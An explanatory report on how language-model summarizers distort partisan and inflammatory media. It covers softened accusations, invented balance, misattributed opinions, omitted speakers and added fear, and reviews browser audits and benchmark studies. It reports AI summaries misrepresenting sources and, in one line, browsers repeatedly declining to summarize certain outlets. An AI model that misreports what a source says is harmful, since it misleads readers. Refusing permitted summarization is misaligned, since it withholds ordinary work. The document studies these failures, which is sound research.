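# How language models distort partisan and inflammatory media when they summarize it

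## What a faithful summary of a partisan text must keep

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten one or more texts while keeping the most important information. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, now dominate the field, as Zhang, Yu and Zhang describe in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024).

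Much of the text people ask language models to summarize is political, including opinion columns, broadcast transcripts, speeches and posts. The authors take sides, and some of them are furious. A summary of a weather report can leave out the writer's tone without losing content. But when a column angrily calls for a senator's removal, the demand and the anger are a large part of its content, and a summary that omits them misrepresents the column.

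Readers now come across such summaries in their web browsers. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet have built-in assistants that summarize the open page on request, and Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran all three on 13,777 American news articles in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*. Search engines also print AI-written answers above their links. The University of Oxford reports that the share of people worldwide who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. The Decoder gives a figure of 34% for summaries among the uses of news chatbots in the same survey. Language models are also applied to public records, and *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses test cases from the European Parliament.

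Take an invented newspaper column about a transit bill. The columnist makes five claims:

1. The bill cuts 40 bus routes.
2. Senator Hale took $200,000 from road builders.
3. Hale "sold out" riders.
4. Voters should remove him.
5. The bill does fund bridge repair.

A model returns this summary: "The article discusses debate over a transit bill. Critics worry about bus service, while supporters say it will modernize the network." Almost every clause is wrong, but the summary is fluent and on topic, so someone who had not read the column would have no reason to doubt it.

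### How a language model writes a summary

Older summarization systems were mostly extractive, meaning they selected sentences from the source and pasted them together. An abstractive system writes new sentences, as a language model does unless the user asks for quotations.

A language model writes a summary one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. From the source, the instruction to summarize it and the summary so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, p(next word | source, summary so far). It picks a likely one, adds it to the summary and repeats the calculation with the longer text. No step in this process compares a finished sentence with the source, although a user can ask the model to check its draft afterwards. The words already written also constrain what follows. Once the model has written "Critics worry about bus service, while", the sentence needs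 a contrasting group, such as supporters, whether or not the column mentions one.

Zhang and colleagues list made-up content among the risks of abstractive summaries and call extractive ones "inherently faithful", which seems too generous for partisan text. An extractive summary consisting of claims 1 and 5 would contain two authentic sentences about a bill that cuts some buses and mends some bridges, but it would leave out Hale. Extraction can also copy a sentence that a columnist quotes only to mock, without the mockery, so that the quotation looks like the columnist's own view.

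The number of sources also matters. Single-document summarization condenses one text, and multi-document summarization condenses several, usually on one topic. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, built a political multi-document test from The Flip Side, which collects passages by left-leaning and right-leaning commentators on the same controversy. Each of the 907 test items has about ten passages, and the model must write one summary of the left's view and another of the right's. In a reference summary for the Hollywood strike, for instance, the left supports the strikers and the right blames the industry's troubles on its embrace of leftist politics.

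A summary of several sources should include both camps when both are in the input. The model may blend them, however. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) calls this "opinion smoothing" and also warns that models may amplify the majority's view. The transit summary has the opposite problem. It presents one author's column as "critics worry, while supporters say," a structure that would be reasonable for a digest of ten articles.

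*An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) separates indicative summaries, which tell the reader what a document contains, from informative ones, which cover its key points. A one-line label on a search page can reasonably be indicative and leave out the $200,000, but it must still describe the document accurately. "An opinion column attacking Senator Hale over a transit bill" does this, while "Debate over a transit bill" misrepresents the column as an account of a debate.

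### Faithfulness, factual accuracy and neutrality

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. Everyday usage treats the two as the same, and so do some professional standards. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a BBC and European Broadcasting Union catalogue of chatbot errors, uses the single heading "accuracy" to cover both whether a claim matches known truth and whether a cited source is relayed correctly.

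A statement in a summary can easily be accurate without being faithful to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary got Goldsmith's surname wrong but correctly placed the election in 2016, a year that did not appear in the article. Xia and colleagues found a sharper case, in which an article gave the wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci and the browser's summary contradicted it by supplying the correct one.

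Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions from background knowledge, but conceded that the field had no consensus on this. Their position is sensible for a sports report but harder to defend for a partisan column, because choosing which true fact to add is itself a political act. Even if Hale did once vote for bus subsidies, adding that fact to the summary would make the columnist's attack milder than the one she wrote.

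Suppose a columnist writes that Hale took $200,000 from road builders, but the real figure is $20,000. A faithful summary keeps the larger figure and attributes it to her: "The columnist says Hale took $200,000 from road builders." If a model silently changes the number to $20,000, it misreports her claim and hides her mistake from the reader. Leaving out "the columnist says" would turn her false claim into the model's own. A summary can be both faithful and accurate if it reports her claim and then adds the correction, clearly marked as coming from another source.

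Language models often fail to say whose opinion they are reporting. In one of the EBU's examples, Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. The source was an interview, and the claim was the opinion of the politician Alexandr Vondra.

When summarizing a partisan column, the summarizer can keep their own voice neutral by attributing every charge to the columnist, but making the columnist's position neutral would turn it into a different position. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *P3SUM* that a good system preserves the author's perspective, and they reject the goal of "de-biasing" news into uniformly neutral summaries.

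Studies of slant measure the political lean that a text conveys through wording, emphasis and selection. If a summary scores as less slanted than its article, that is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't on its own show that anything went missing. Xia and colleagues scored slant with a model judge, a language model that rates texts in place of people. They told the judge to disregard the ideology of anyone the author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. Under that rule, a faithful summary of a slanted column can score as centrist because it presents the slant as the columnist's view.

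A summary of a hateful column can report the columnist's abuse of a minority without joining in, as long as it attributes the abuse to her. Philosophers of language call this mentioning words rather than using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows why software needs the distinction. Criticizing someone for calling vaccines dangerous repeats the words of the original claim, and the language models tested often confused the two and flagged the criticism as harmful. The summary also doesn't have to reprint a slur to be faithful. "The columnist describes the group as subhuman" preserves the substance, while "the columnist discusses immigration" omits the abuse, which protects the columnist more than anyone else.

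### Calm descriptions and calmed texts

A faithful summary can describe an angry text calmly, but it must keep the severity of the text's accusations. For example, "the author accuses the senator of treachery" and "the author raises concerns about the senator" are both calm, and neither contains an insult in the summarizer's own voice. But the second leaves out the grave accusation and suggests that the author only has reservations.

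Deas and McKeown split a perspective into its stance (for or against), its object (for or against what), its intensity and its reasoning. For groups of documents, they add the degree of consensus. Stance here means a favourable, neutral or hostile attitude to a named person, party or policy. They illustrate intensity with the difference between "praises" and "supports". When a summary changes "accuses of treachery" to "raises concerns", the object stays the same and the stance is still negative, so the loss is almost entirely in intensity. Softening means that a summary expresses a weaker stance, slant or emotion than its source, and sharpening means that it expresses a stronger one.

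The reporting verb strongly affects how clearly a summary conveys the author's position. In the audit by Xia and colleagues, two browsers summarized the same article. Comet wrote that the author "argues that blaming Trump" for an event "is misleading". Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible", and added that it calls a critic's account oversimplified. Edge's wording turns the author's conclusion into an open question, while Comet's states the author's position from the start and is no angrier.

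Common definitions of faithfulness can allow a summary to soften a partisan text's accusations. Under the rating instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence counts as consistent with its source even if it omits specific details or replaces them with broader terms, as long as it preserves the original meaning. A hurried rater could well accept "raises concerns" as a broader term for "accuses of treachery." *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) addresses this gap by requiring a summary to include the key content of a perspective as well as exclude what the sources don't support. These two requirements can be measured as claim recall, the share of the source's important claims that the summary keeps, and claim support, the share of the summary's claims that the source backs.

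Partisanship and inflammatory language are separate, and a summarizer can mishandle either. A partisan text takes a side, while an inflammatory one insults, threatens or alarms. A dry policy paper for a party's tax plan is partisan but not inflammatory, and a furious post about a cancelled train may have no political content. In the transit column, claim 4 is partisan in that it takes a side against Hale, and the phrase "sold out" makes it inflammatory.

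The labels from Xia and colleagues suggest that ideological slant and anger often occur separately in ordinary news. Their judge found slant in 5,396 of the 13,777 articles and graded 5,182 of those as moderate, a grade that excludes emotionally charged language. It found anger in 8,198 articles, so at least 2,802 had anger but no slant. These figures are rough because the judge matched a human annotator about 80% of the time on each measure, and its anger label could cover the anger of people in the story, such as protesters, as well as the writer's. The sample is also milder than the web at large because the researchers had to leave out Breitbart and ZeroHedge, which the browsers kept declining to summarize.

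### Marking the transit-bill summary

Set against the column, the 21 words of the summary come out like this.

| Words in the summary | What the column contains | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| "discusses debate over a transit bill" | One author arguing one case | Invented balance |
| "Critics" | The columnist alone | Attribution error |
| "worry about bus service" | The bill cuts 40 bus routes (claim 1) | Softening, and omission of the number |
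| "supporters say it will modernize the network" | Nothing of the kind | Invented balance |
| No words at all | The $200,000, "sold out", the call to remove Hale, the bridge repair (claims 2 to 5) | Omission |

An omission is an important claim or speaker in the source that the summary leaves out. This summary omits four of the column's five claims and keeps only a trace of the fifth. The omissions also shift the subject from Hale to a bill.

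Attribution errors, which credit a statement to the wrong speaker or state a speaker's opinion as fact, are easy to miss. Replacing a named speaker with "critics" makes one person's argument look like the view of an unnamed group, and the reader cannot tell who made it. The EBU records a case in which Google's Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" accused Viktor Orbán of undermining democratic institutions. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had taken no such position.

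Invented balance means an opposing view, a debate or a concession that the source does not contain. The columnist does concede that the bill pays for bridge repair, and the model could have used that point in the bill's favor. Oddly, the summary instead cites the modernized network, which no one in the column mentions.

Softening overlaps with the rest. The word "worry" weakens claim 1 by turning a checkable statement about 40 routes into a feeling. Leaving out "sold out" and the call to remove Hale weakens the column further, and a marker could reasonably count those losses as omission, softening or both. The summary misreports the column whether or not readers are better off with the milder version.

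Lack of space is a poor reason to omit a writer's accusation or call to action. "A columnist says a transit bill cuts 40 bus routes, accuses Senator Hale of selling out riders, and urges voters to remove him" takes 23 words, two more than the original. It leaves out the bridge repair funding and the $200,000 that the columnist says Hale took from road builders. That is a real loss, since the $200,000 reads as the evidence for the accusation. A 38-word summary can include everything: "The columnist says that Senator Hale took $200,000 from road builders and sold out bus riders, and urges voters to remove him. By the columnist's account, the transit bill cuts 40 bus routes but does fund bridge repair."

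## Changes of tone: softening and sharpening

Researchers usually measure softening and sharpening by scoring the tone of the source and the summary on the same scale and comparing the two. The transit-bill column, for example, would score as angry and its summary as calm.

Xia and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in their July 2026 browser audit. The audit is good evidence about the summaries ordinary users would see, although its headline percentages make the softening look larger than it is.

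### How the browser audit worked

The team chose 15 US news outlets, five each from the left, center and right, using ratings by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They include MSNBC and The New York Times on the left, the Associated Press and Reuters in the center, and The Wall Street Journal and Fox News on the right. From each outlet, the team randomly selected 1,000 political articles dated between January 2024 and June 2025.

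In February and March 2026, a script opened each live page in Chrome, Edge and Comet, requested a summary from the browser's built-in assistant and saved the answer. Each article got a new conversation so that one page could not influence the next summary. The team used only each browser's default request, and the same models might write differently under a careful prompt. The team dropped very short articles, video and podcast pages, and any article that at least one browser failed to summarize. This left 13,777 articles with three summaries each, or 41,331 summaries.

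They then scored articles and summaries with the same instruments. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rated slant on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and rated anger and fear as none, moderate or strong. A smaller classifier, trained on more than six million Facebook posts by news outlets, labeled texts as negative or not, based on negative emotion, insults, sarcasm and strongly critical wording. Using the same instruments gives some protection against a judge that overrates anger, since it should overrate it in both the article and the summary.

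The first four columns below give the share of angry, negative, fearful or slanted articles whose summary scored lower on that quality. The last column gives the share of articles without the quality whose summary gained it.

| Quality | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average | Added, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 73% | 53% | 42% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 36% | 37% | 31% | 34.8% | 8.8% |
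| Fear | 27% | 20% | 17% | 21.2% | 11.7% |
| Slant | 43% | 29% | 20% | 31% | 5.3% |

Edge softened anger, fear and slant the most, and it reduced right-leaning slant much more than left-leaning slant. It added fear when summarizing 6% of the articles that had none, compared with 14% for Comet and 15% for Chrome. Since 94.7% of neutral articles kept a neutral summary, the other 5.3% must have gained a slant. The audit's headline figure for added slant is 2.6%, which appears to be an average of shifts to the left and shifts to the right.

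The summaries also lost much of the articles' personal voice. Another classifier labelled 996 articles as mainly opinion or personal experience, but only 361 of Edge's summaries, 318 of Chrome's and 270 of Comet's. Xia and colleagues count this as better journalistic writing. In a column, however, the opinion is the content, although part of the drop reflects correct attribution of opinions to the author. The summaries were also less vivid, with the number of highly engaging texts falling from 2,305 articles to between 549 and 961 summaries, depending on the browser.

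### Apparent softening when nothing has changed

Percentages like "56.1% of angry articles" are based on articles that an imperfect instrument labeled as angry, some of them wrongly. When the same instrument scores the summaries, many of those errors don't recur, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 texts are partisan and the rest are neutral, and that a classifier mislabels 10% of each kind. On the first pass, it labels 360 partisan texts and 60 neutral ones as partisan, for a total of 420. Suppose also that the "summaries" are exact copies of the texts, and that the classifier's errors on the second pass are independent of those on the first. It then labels 36 of the 360 partisan texts and 54 of the 60 neutral ones as neutral. Classifier error alone therefore makes 90 of the 420 texts, or 21%, appear softened.

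Labels also change from neutral to partisan. The 580 texts labeled neutral include 40 partisan ones that the classifier missed on the first pass. On the second pass, it catches 36 of these and mislabels 54 of the truly neutral texts, so 90 labels change in this direction too. The number of partisan labels therefore stays at 420.

This example is close to a worst case because it assumes the errors on the two passes are independent. An article and its summary share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so GPT-5.2 probably makes many of the same mistakes on both, and a repeated mistake causes no drift. Still, 21% is uncomfortably close to some of the figures in the table, such as Comet's 20% for slant.

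Random error of this kind moves as many texts into a category as out of it, so only the excess of texts moving out is evidence of softening. The excess is large for anger, where on average about 4,600 articles received a less angry summary and only about 130 calm articles received an angry one. For slant the corresponding numbers are about 1,650 and 440, so random error could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent softening. Xia and colleagues' significance tests compare movement in the two directions, and the overall reductions passed them. Some softening is therefore real, but the headline percentages still include changes that random error could explain.

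### What the totals show

Comparing totals is a simpler check. In the example, the number of partisan texts was 420 before and after, which correctly indicates that nothing had changed. The audit's appendix reports how many articles and how many summaries received each label, and adding up the moderate and strong levels gives these totals:

| Label | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
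| Angry | 8,198 | 2,788 | 4,582 | 5,592 |
| Negative | 6,759 | 4,857 | 4,824 | 5,283 |
| Fearful | 10,693 | 9,001 | 9,891 | 9,969 |
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 2,182 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 1,292 | 2,133 | 2,469 |

Anger fell by 66% in Edge's summaries, 44% in Chrome's and 32% in Comet's. GPT-5.2 found strong anger in 791 articles, but in only 37 of Edge's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 249 of Comet's.

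The results for slant are different. Edge's summaries include about half as many right-leaning texts as the articles do, and Chrome's include about 14% fewer. Comet's number barely changes, from 2,477 articles to 2,469 summaries. Yet by the percentage method, Comet softened 19% of right-leaning articles, or about 470, so a few hundred other summaries must have gained a right-leaning label. The totals can't show whether Comet mostly left slant alone or softened some articles and sharpened about as many others. Scoring every original article twice would show how many of these label changes could come from the judge's inconsistency.

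Another pattern in the audit looks like drift. Summaries lost slant most often when an article's leaning was opposite to its outlet's. Right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets received a more neutral summary 62% of the time, compared with 42% for right-leaning articles in centrist outlets. For left-leaning articles, the figures were 45% in right-leaning outlets and 41% in centrist ones. Xia and colleagues also found that when summaries of neutral articles gained a slant, it tended to be the outlet's. They suggest that the browsers may respond to the outlet's leaning, or that the articles differ.

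Labeling errors would produce the same pattern. Suppose that only 50 of an outlet's 1,000 articles lean left. A classifier with a 10% error rate would label 45 of them correctly and mislabel 95 others as left-leaning, so most of the 140 articles with that label would not lean left. On a second pass, it would call 90 of the 140 neutral, an apparent softening rate of 64%. The rarer a slant is in an outlet, the more often its label is wrong, and the more often that label disappears on rescoring.

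Totals do not remove every problem, because a summary has less room for anger than an article. The anger label can cover people in the story as well as the writer, so one furious marcher mentioned late in an article could be enough to have it labeled moderately angry. A summary that leaves out the marcher would then be labeled calm, even though the reporter was never angry. The drop in anger therefore reliably describes how the summaries read, but it is a less certain measure of how much they soften the author's own anger.

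### Calmer replies and more emotional edits

Language models also soften emotional tone in other tasks. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) examines how models reply to and continue posts from Reddit and Twitter. When the original post expressed anger, disgust, fear or sadness, a considerable share of the generated text was neutral, or even expressed joy or surprise. This isn't unfaithful, since a reply doesn't have to match the mood of a post. But it suggests that compression isn't the only reason summaries lose anger, because continuing a post doesn't require compressing it.

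Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, publishes AI summaries of its users' posts. Liu and Zhang's *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* traces the bias in these summaries to two steps. The system first selects a sample of posts and then summarizes it, and either step can make the result more positive than the discussion. If the sample leaves out angry posts, even a faithful summary of it will misrepresent the mood on the platform.

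Models do not always remove emotion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that they add emotional language when they edit argumentative essays, as measured with a list that links English words to emotions. When people revised the essays, the density of emotional words usually changed by less than 5%. When language models revised them, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. Counting words is a crude way to measure tone, and positive words increased more than negative ones. Even so, these results are evidence against the idea that models simply prefer bland prose. A model may strengthen the language of an essay it is asked to improve, even though it will usually soften an angry article it is asked to summarize.

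### How a summary sharpens its source

A summary can also be harsher than its source without adding anything. In the transit column, the writer concedes that the bill funds bridge repair. A summary could read, "The columnist says Senator Hale took $200,000 from road builders and sold out bus riders." Both charges are in the column, but the summary omits the concession and puts the charges closer together. A reader could easily conclude that the columnist accuses Hale of taking a bribe.

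Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. If four paragraphs of a 20-paragraph article criticize a policy and the other sixteen give background, figures and replies, criticism takes up 20% of the text. If the criticism is the main point, a three-sentence summary will probably give it at least one sentence, and perhaps two, which raises its share to 33% or 67%. The summary is then more negative than the article, even though the summarizer made a reasonable choice about what matters most.

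Xia and colleagues found this pattern when they read the articles that all three browsers had made more fearful (70 articles) or more negative (159). One was an MSNBC article about the "DOGE dividend", a proposal to send Americans checks from the savings of a federal cost-cutting drive. The article had 20 paragraphs of background, quotations from both sides and detailed calculations. The summaries opened with the flat statement that the checks were "almost certainly not going to happen and were never realistic". An article in The Hill gave a nuanced account of a contested Democratic primary, but the summaries used words such as "flashpoint", "conflict" and "tension".

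Removing a hedge can also sharpen a criticism. One article said Donald Trump had made "few attempts" to win back his rival Nikki Haley and her supporters, and a summary said he had made none. The audit counts this change as a factual error.

Even the order of the facts affects tone. One article began by reporting that firefighters had brought a fire under control, then described how it started. The summaries kept both facts but put them in chronological order, so they opened with a fire breaking out rather than the reassuring news the reporter had put first. The judge scored them as more fearful than the article.

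On average, the browsers added fear to 11.7% of the articles that had none. The rates were higher for threatening subjects.

| Topic | Fear added to articles without it | Fear reduced in articles with it |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 22% | 17% |
| Israel and the Middle East | 20% | 18% |
| Crime | 18% | 17% |
| US election | 8% | 30% |

For immigration, Israel and the Middle East, and crime, the rate of adding fear was higher than the rate of reducing it. This doesn't mean more summaries gained fear than lost it, because the two rates are calculated over different sets of articles, and more than three-quarters of the articles across the audit expressed fear to begin with. The gaps within those three topics are also too small to be statistically significant, though the contrast with election coverage is clearer. The judge agreed with human annotators least often on fear, matching them 74%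 of the time, and a sentence about checks that won't arrive doesn't obviously express fear.

Still, there is a plausible reason why fear survives summarizing better than anger. Anger often comes from the writer's choice of words, which an abstractive summary replaces, while fear often comes from the events, which the summary has to report. A sentence about a shooting is frightening even when it is written calmly. A summary can therefore lose the writer's outrage about a crime and still mention the crime earlier than the article did.

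### Changes in both directions

Averages can hide changes in tone, because softened and sharpened summaries cancel out. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) instead counted every change. They had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, which the team called the text's framing. On average across both collections, 21.86% of summaries had a different label from their source.

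The interviews are the more relevant half. Percentages here are shares of all the interviews.

| Model | Any change | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 13.1% | 7.3% |

All four models softened negative interviews somewhat more often than they sharpened neutral ones, but the difference was under three percentage points for every model except Phi-3-mini. Complete reversals between negative and positive made up less than 1%. The average tone of Llama-3-8B's summaries hardly changed, although about one in six had moved between neutral and negative.

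It is unclear how many of those changes are real, because random labeling errors would also produce nearly equal numbers of changes in both directions. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews and found them right 92% of the time, but they did not check its labels on interviews. If the 8% of errors fell independently on sources and summaries, two labels for the same unchanged text would disagree about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). For the Amazon reviews, three of the four models had change rates between 14.5% and 16%, close to the rate expected from labeling errors alone.

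The true error is probably smaller, because some reviewers give a star rating that doesn't match their words. GPT-4o-mini would then be marked wrong on both the review and the summary, without creating a difference between them. The rates for interviews are also well above 15%. But the common interpretation of this result, that models reframe about one text in five, assumes that every disagreement between labels reflects a change in the text.

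One of the paper's examples shows how hard these labels are to assign. A reviewer calls a Samsung tablet "fun" and "useful", loves the apps and the wallpaper, complains about storage and battery life, and returns it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary gives half a sentence to the praise and the rest to the complaints and the return. The judge labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary does sound harsher, because it omits most of the praise. But the reviewer also wrote "I am disappointed" and sent the tablet back, so a reader could defend labeling the review negative too.

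### Slant, from the extremes to the center

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that summarization systems changed the political stance (called slant in other studies) of news articles in more than half of cases. They used 500 articles to test six systems, including two GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI and older summarizers such as BART and T5. A classifier labeled every article and summary as left, center or right. The labels matched for only 38–45% of summaries, and about a quarter of the summaries shifted to the partisan extremes.

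These results helped raise the question of whether summaries preserve an author's politics, but they are a poor guide to how often current models fail to do so. Three labels assigned at random, in equal numbers, would match a third of the time, which is not much worse than 38%. For ChatGPT, 35% of the summaries were labeled as leaning the opposite way from the article, left to right or the reverse, and it is hard to believe that ChatGPT reversed the politics of that many articles.

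Liu and colleagues also applied the classifier to the reference summaries in two standard news collections, which researchers use as models of good summarizing. By this measure, 57% of the summaries in one collection and 61% in the other changed the article's stance. The team concluded that even the standard summaries fail to preserve perspective. That may be partly true, since a one-sentence summary has to leave out most of an argument. A simpler explanation is that the classifier often labels a long text and a short one differently, whatever the short one contains.

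Newer models seem to drift toward the center instead. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They used 1,000 articles, split equally among left, center and right as labeled by AllSides, a company that rates the bias of American news. Each model summarized every article four times in about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. One instruction asked for a faithful summary, and the others asked for a centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning one. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then labeled all the summaries.

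Most of the models had trouble writing slanted summaries even on request. The exception was Grok 4, whose slant the judge recognized in 95% of left-leaning summaries and 83% of right-leaning ones. For GPT-5 the figures were 89% and 61%, and for Qwen 3, a smaller model that anyone can download, they were 12% and 7%. When a model missed the requested slant, the judge usually labeled the summary as centrist and rarely as belonging to the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this "center-collapse". The judge's success with Grok 4 suggests that it can detect slant in short texts, so the other models' wording probably was more centrist. But writing a slanted summary on request is a different skill from preserving an article's slant.

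The faithful summaries test that skill more directly. For the five largest commercial systems in the study, the judge's label matched the article's AllSides label only 41–44% of the time. However, the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also often disagreed with AllSides on the original articles. In a separate sample of 12,000 from the same collection, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.205, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one-third, so this kappa corresponds to 1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3, or 47% of articles. Summaries that preserved their articles' slant could therefore be expected to match the AllSides label at most about 47% of the time, and the five systems fell short of that by roughly three to six percentage points.

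## Claims and voices that are left out

A 50-word summary of a 1,000-word column has to leave out most of it, so omission isn't a fault in itself. Omission distorts the column when the missing claim is central, such as the call to remove Senator Hale. It also distorts a larger set of texts when the summaries repeatedly leave out the same kinds of claims or speakers. Suppose each debate has ten speakers and each summary has room for three. If the model chose three at random each time, each speaker would appear in about 30% of the summaries. If it always favored the opening speakers, someone who usually spoke sixth would almost never appear, although no single summary would look unfair.

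High claim support doesn't rule out omissions. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, the articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary. On that measure, the one-sentence summary "The columnist says the transit bill funds bridge repair" would score 100% if it were accurate, even if it left out the columnist's other claims. Finding omissions requires starting from the source and checking which of its claims appear in the summary, as claim recall does.

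### Tracing a summary back to its sources

Deas and McKeown measured how much each passage contributed to the summaries in PoliSum, their test set of 907 groups of opinion passages. Each group comes with a one-sentence, human-written reference summary for each side. They asked 11 models to write the same kind of pair. Every model got each group twice, with left-leaning and right-leaning passages alternating, starting once with a left-leaning passage and once with a right-leaning one.

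To estimate how much a model had used each passage, they calculated its extractive fragment coverage. This is the share of the summary's words that belong to sequences also found in the passage:

coverage = total length of the shared sequences ÷ number of words in the summary

A sequence can be a single word. The seven-word summary "The left says Hale sold out riders" shares "Hale sold out" and "riders" with the passage "Senator Hale sold out bus riders", so the coverage is 4/7, or 57%. A second passage, "Hale betrayed everyone who takes the bus", makes much the same accusation but shares only "the" and "Hale" with the summary, so the coverage is 2/7, or 29%. Coverage therefore measures how much of a summary's wording comes from a passage, which is only a rough guide to how much of its content does.

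By this measure, the larger models drew mostly on the side they were supposed to summarize. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral-7B, which are older or smaller, drew about equally on both sides, whichever one they were assigned.

Even the better models tended to build a summary from a few passages instead of combining all of them. For Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, the human-written summary of the right's view was that the right applauded it. Mistral-7B, Mixtral and GPT-4o all wrote that Republicans had respected the norms for appointing judges, and none of them mentioned the applause.

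But the human summary leaves out the argument about norms. Six political science students rated how well a sample of summaries captured the passages and gave GPT-4o higher average marks than the human writers, most clearly for reasoning (2.9 against 1.8). GPT-4o's summaries were also longer, at about 40 tokens against 20. A human reference summary is one reasonable selection of claims, so a claim it leaves out may still be important.

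### Who speaks first

All 11 models drew most on the first passage they received, and passages generally contributed less the later they came. The decline was smallest for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, though both still drew more on early passages than the human-written reference summaries did. That difference is weak evidence of human habits, because Deas and McKeown shuffled the passages for the test and the human writers never saw the shuffled order.

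In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize debates from the European Parliament and found that speeches in the middle of a debate were systematically the most likely to be left out. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't help, but summarizing each speech separately before combining the summaries significantly reduced the effect. To measure how well each speaker was represented, they extracted everything a summary credited to that speaker and compared it with what the speaker said. Common scoring methods can miss omissions because they can reward a summary that ignores one speaker as long as it includes another with similar views.

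Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that the order of the source articles had no significant effect. Their test set, FairNews, groups 742 full news articles into 181 events, each covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet, as rated by AllSides. They tested 13 openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, placing the articles either in random order or with a left, center or right article first.

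Article order may appear to matter less in FairNews partly because the summaries have more space. The models typically wrote a few hundred words about each event, which has about four articles, whereas PoliSum summarizes ten passages in two sentences. The comparison could also miss a preference for the first article. If a model favors whichever article comes first, its summaries will be unbalanced in a different direction each time the articles are reordered. Two of the fairness scores measure only the size of the imbalance, so they would be about the same for every ordering. FairNews is therefore weak evidence that order no longer matters.

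### The angriest passages

Deas and McKeown measured the density of "arousing" words, those that convey excitement or agitation, in each passage. Every model drew less on passages with very many of these words, though the researchers had expected the opposite, and also less on passages with very few. The angriest commentators on an issue would therefore tend to contribute less to the summary of their own side.

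The human-written reference summaries showed the same pattern more weakly, and the largest models were the least affected. Deas and McKeown suggest that passages at either extreme may express views that differ from the rest of the group, which makes them harder to fit into one sentence. If so, some of the loss would be an ordinary result of summarizing ten people at once.

Softening could produce the same result. If a passage says that Hale "betrayed" riders and the summary says he "let them down", the accusation survives in a weaker form, but the passage's coverage falls because the two no longer share the word. Extraction coverage can't distinguish a model that ignored an angry passage from one that used it but softened it. To tell them apart, someone would have to list the claims in the angriest passages and check which ones appear in the summary in any wording.

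### Opinions that few people hold

Concern about whose opinions summaries leave out predates today's language models. In 2018 and 2019, Shandilya, Dash and their colleagues studied fairness in extractive summarization. Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that summaries of tweets and other opinions underrepresent minority groups. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later study in which GPT-2, BART and T5, all from 2019, favored left-of-center opinions when summarizing social media posts. Deas and McKeown point to research from 2023 in which newer language models also represented tweets and reviews unfairly. These results establish that the problem exists, but they don't measure how common it is in current systems.

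Whether a summary leaves out too much of one side depends on what counts as fair. Suppose that 70 of 100 tweets support a bill and 30 oppose it. A proportional summary that selects ten tweets would include seven supporters and three opponents, while an equal one would include five of each. Proportional summaries reflect opinion among the people who posted, but they also give more space to a side that floods the platform with near-identical messages. Equal summaries can make a fringe view seem to be held by half the public. Even under strict proportionality, a view held by 5% of people would get only five words in a 100-word summary, which is hardly enough to state it.

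*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests newer models on a larger scale. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans wrote their opinions. The researchers had 18 models summarize them and scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion. The models systematically underrepresented minority views, and the order of the opinions also affected the results.

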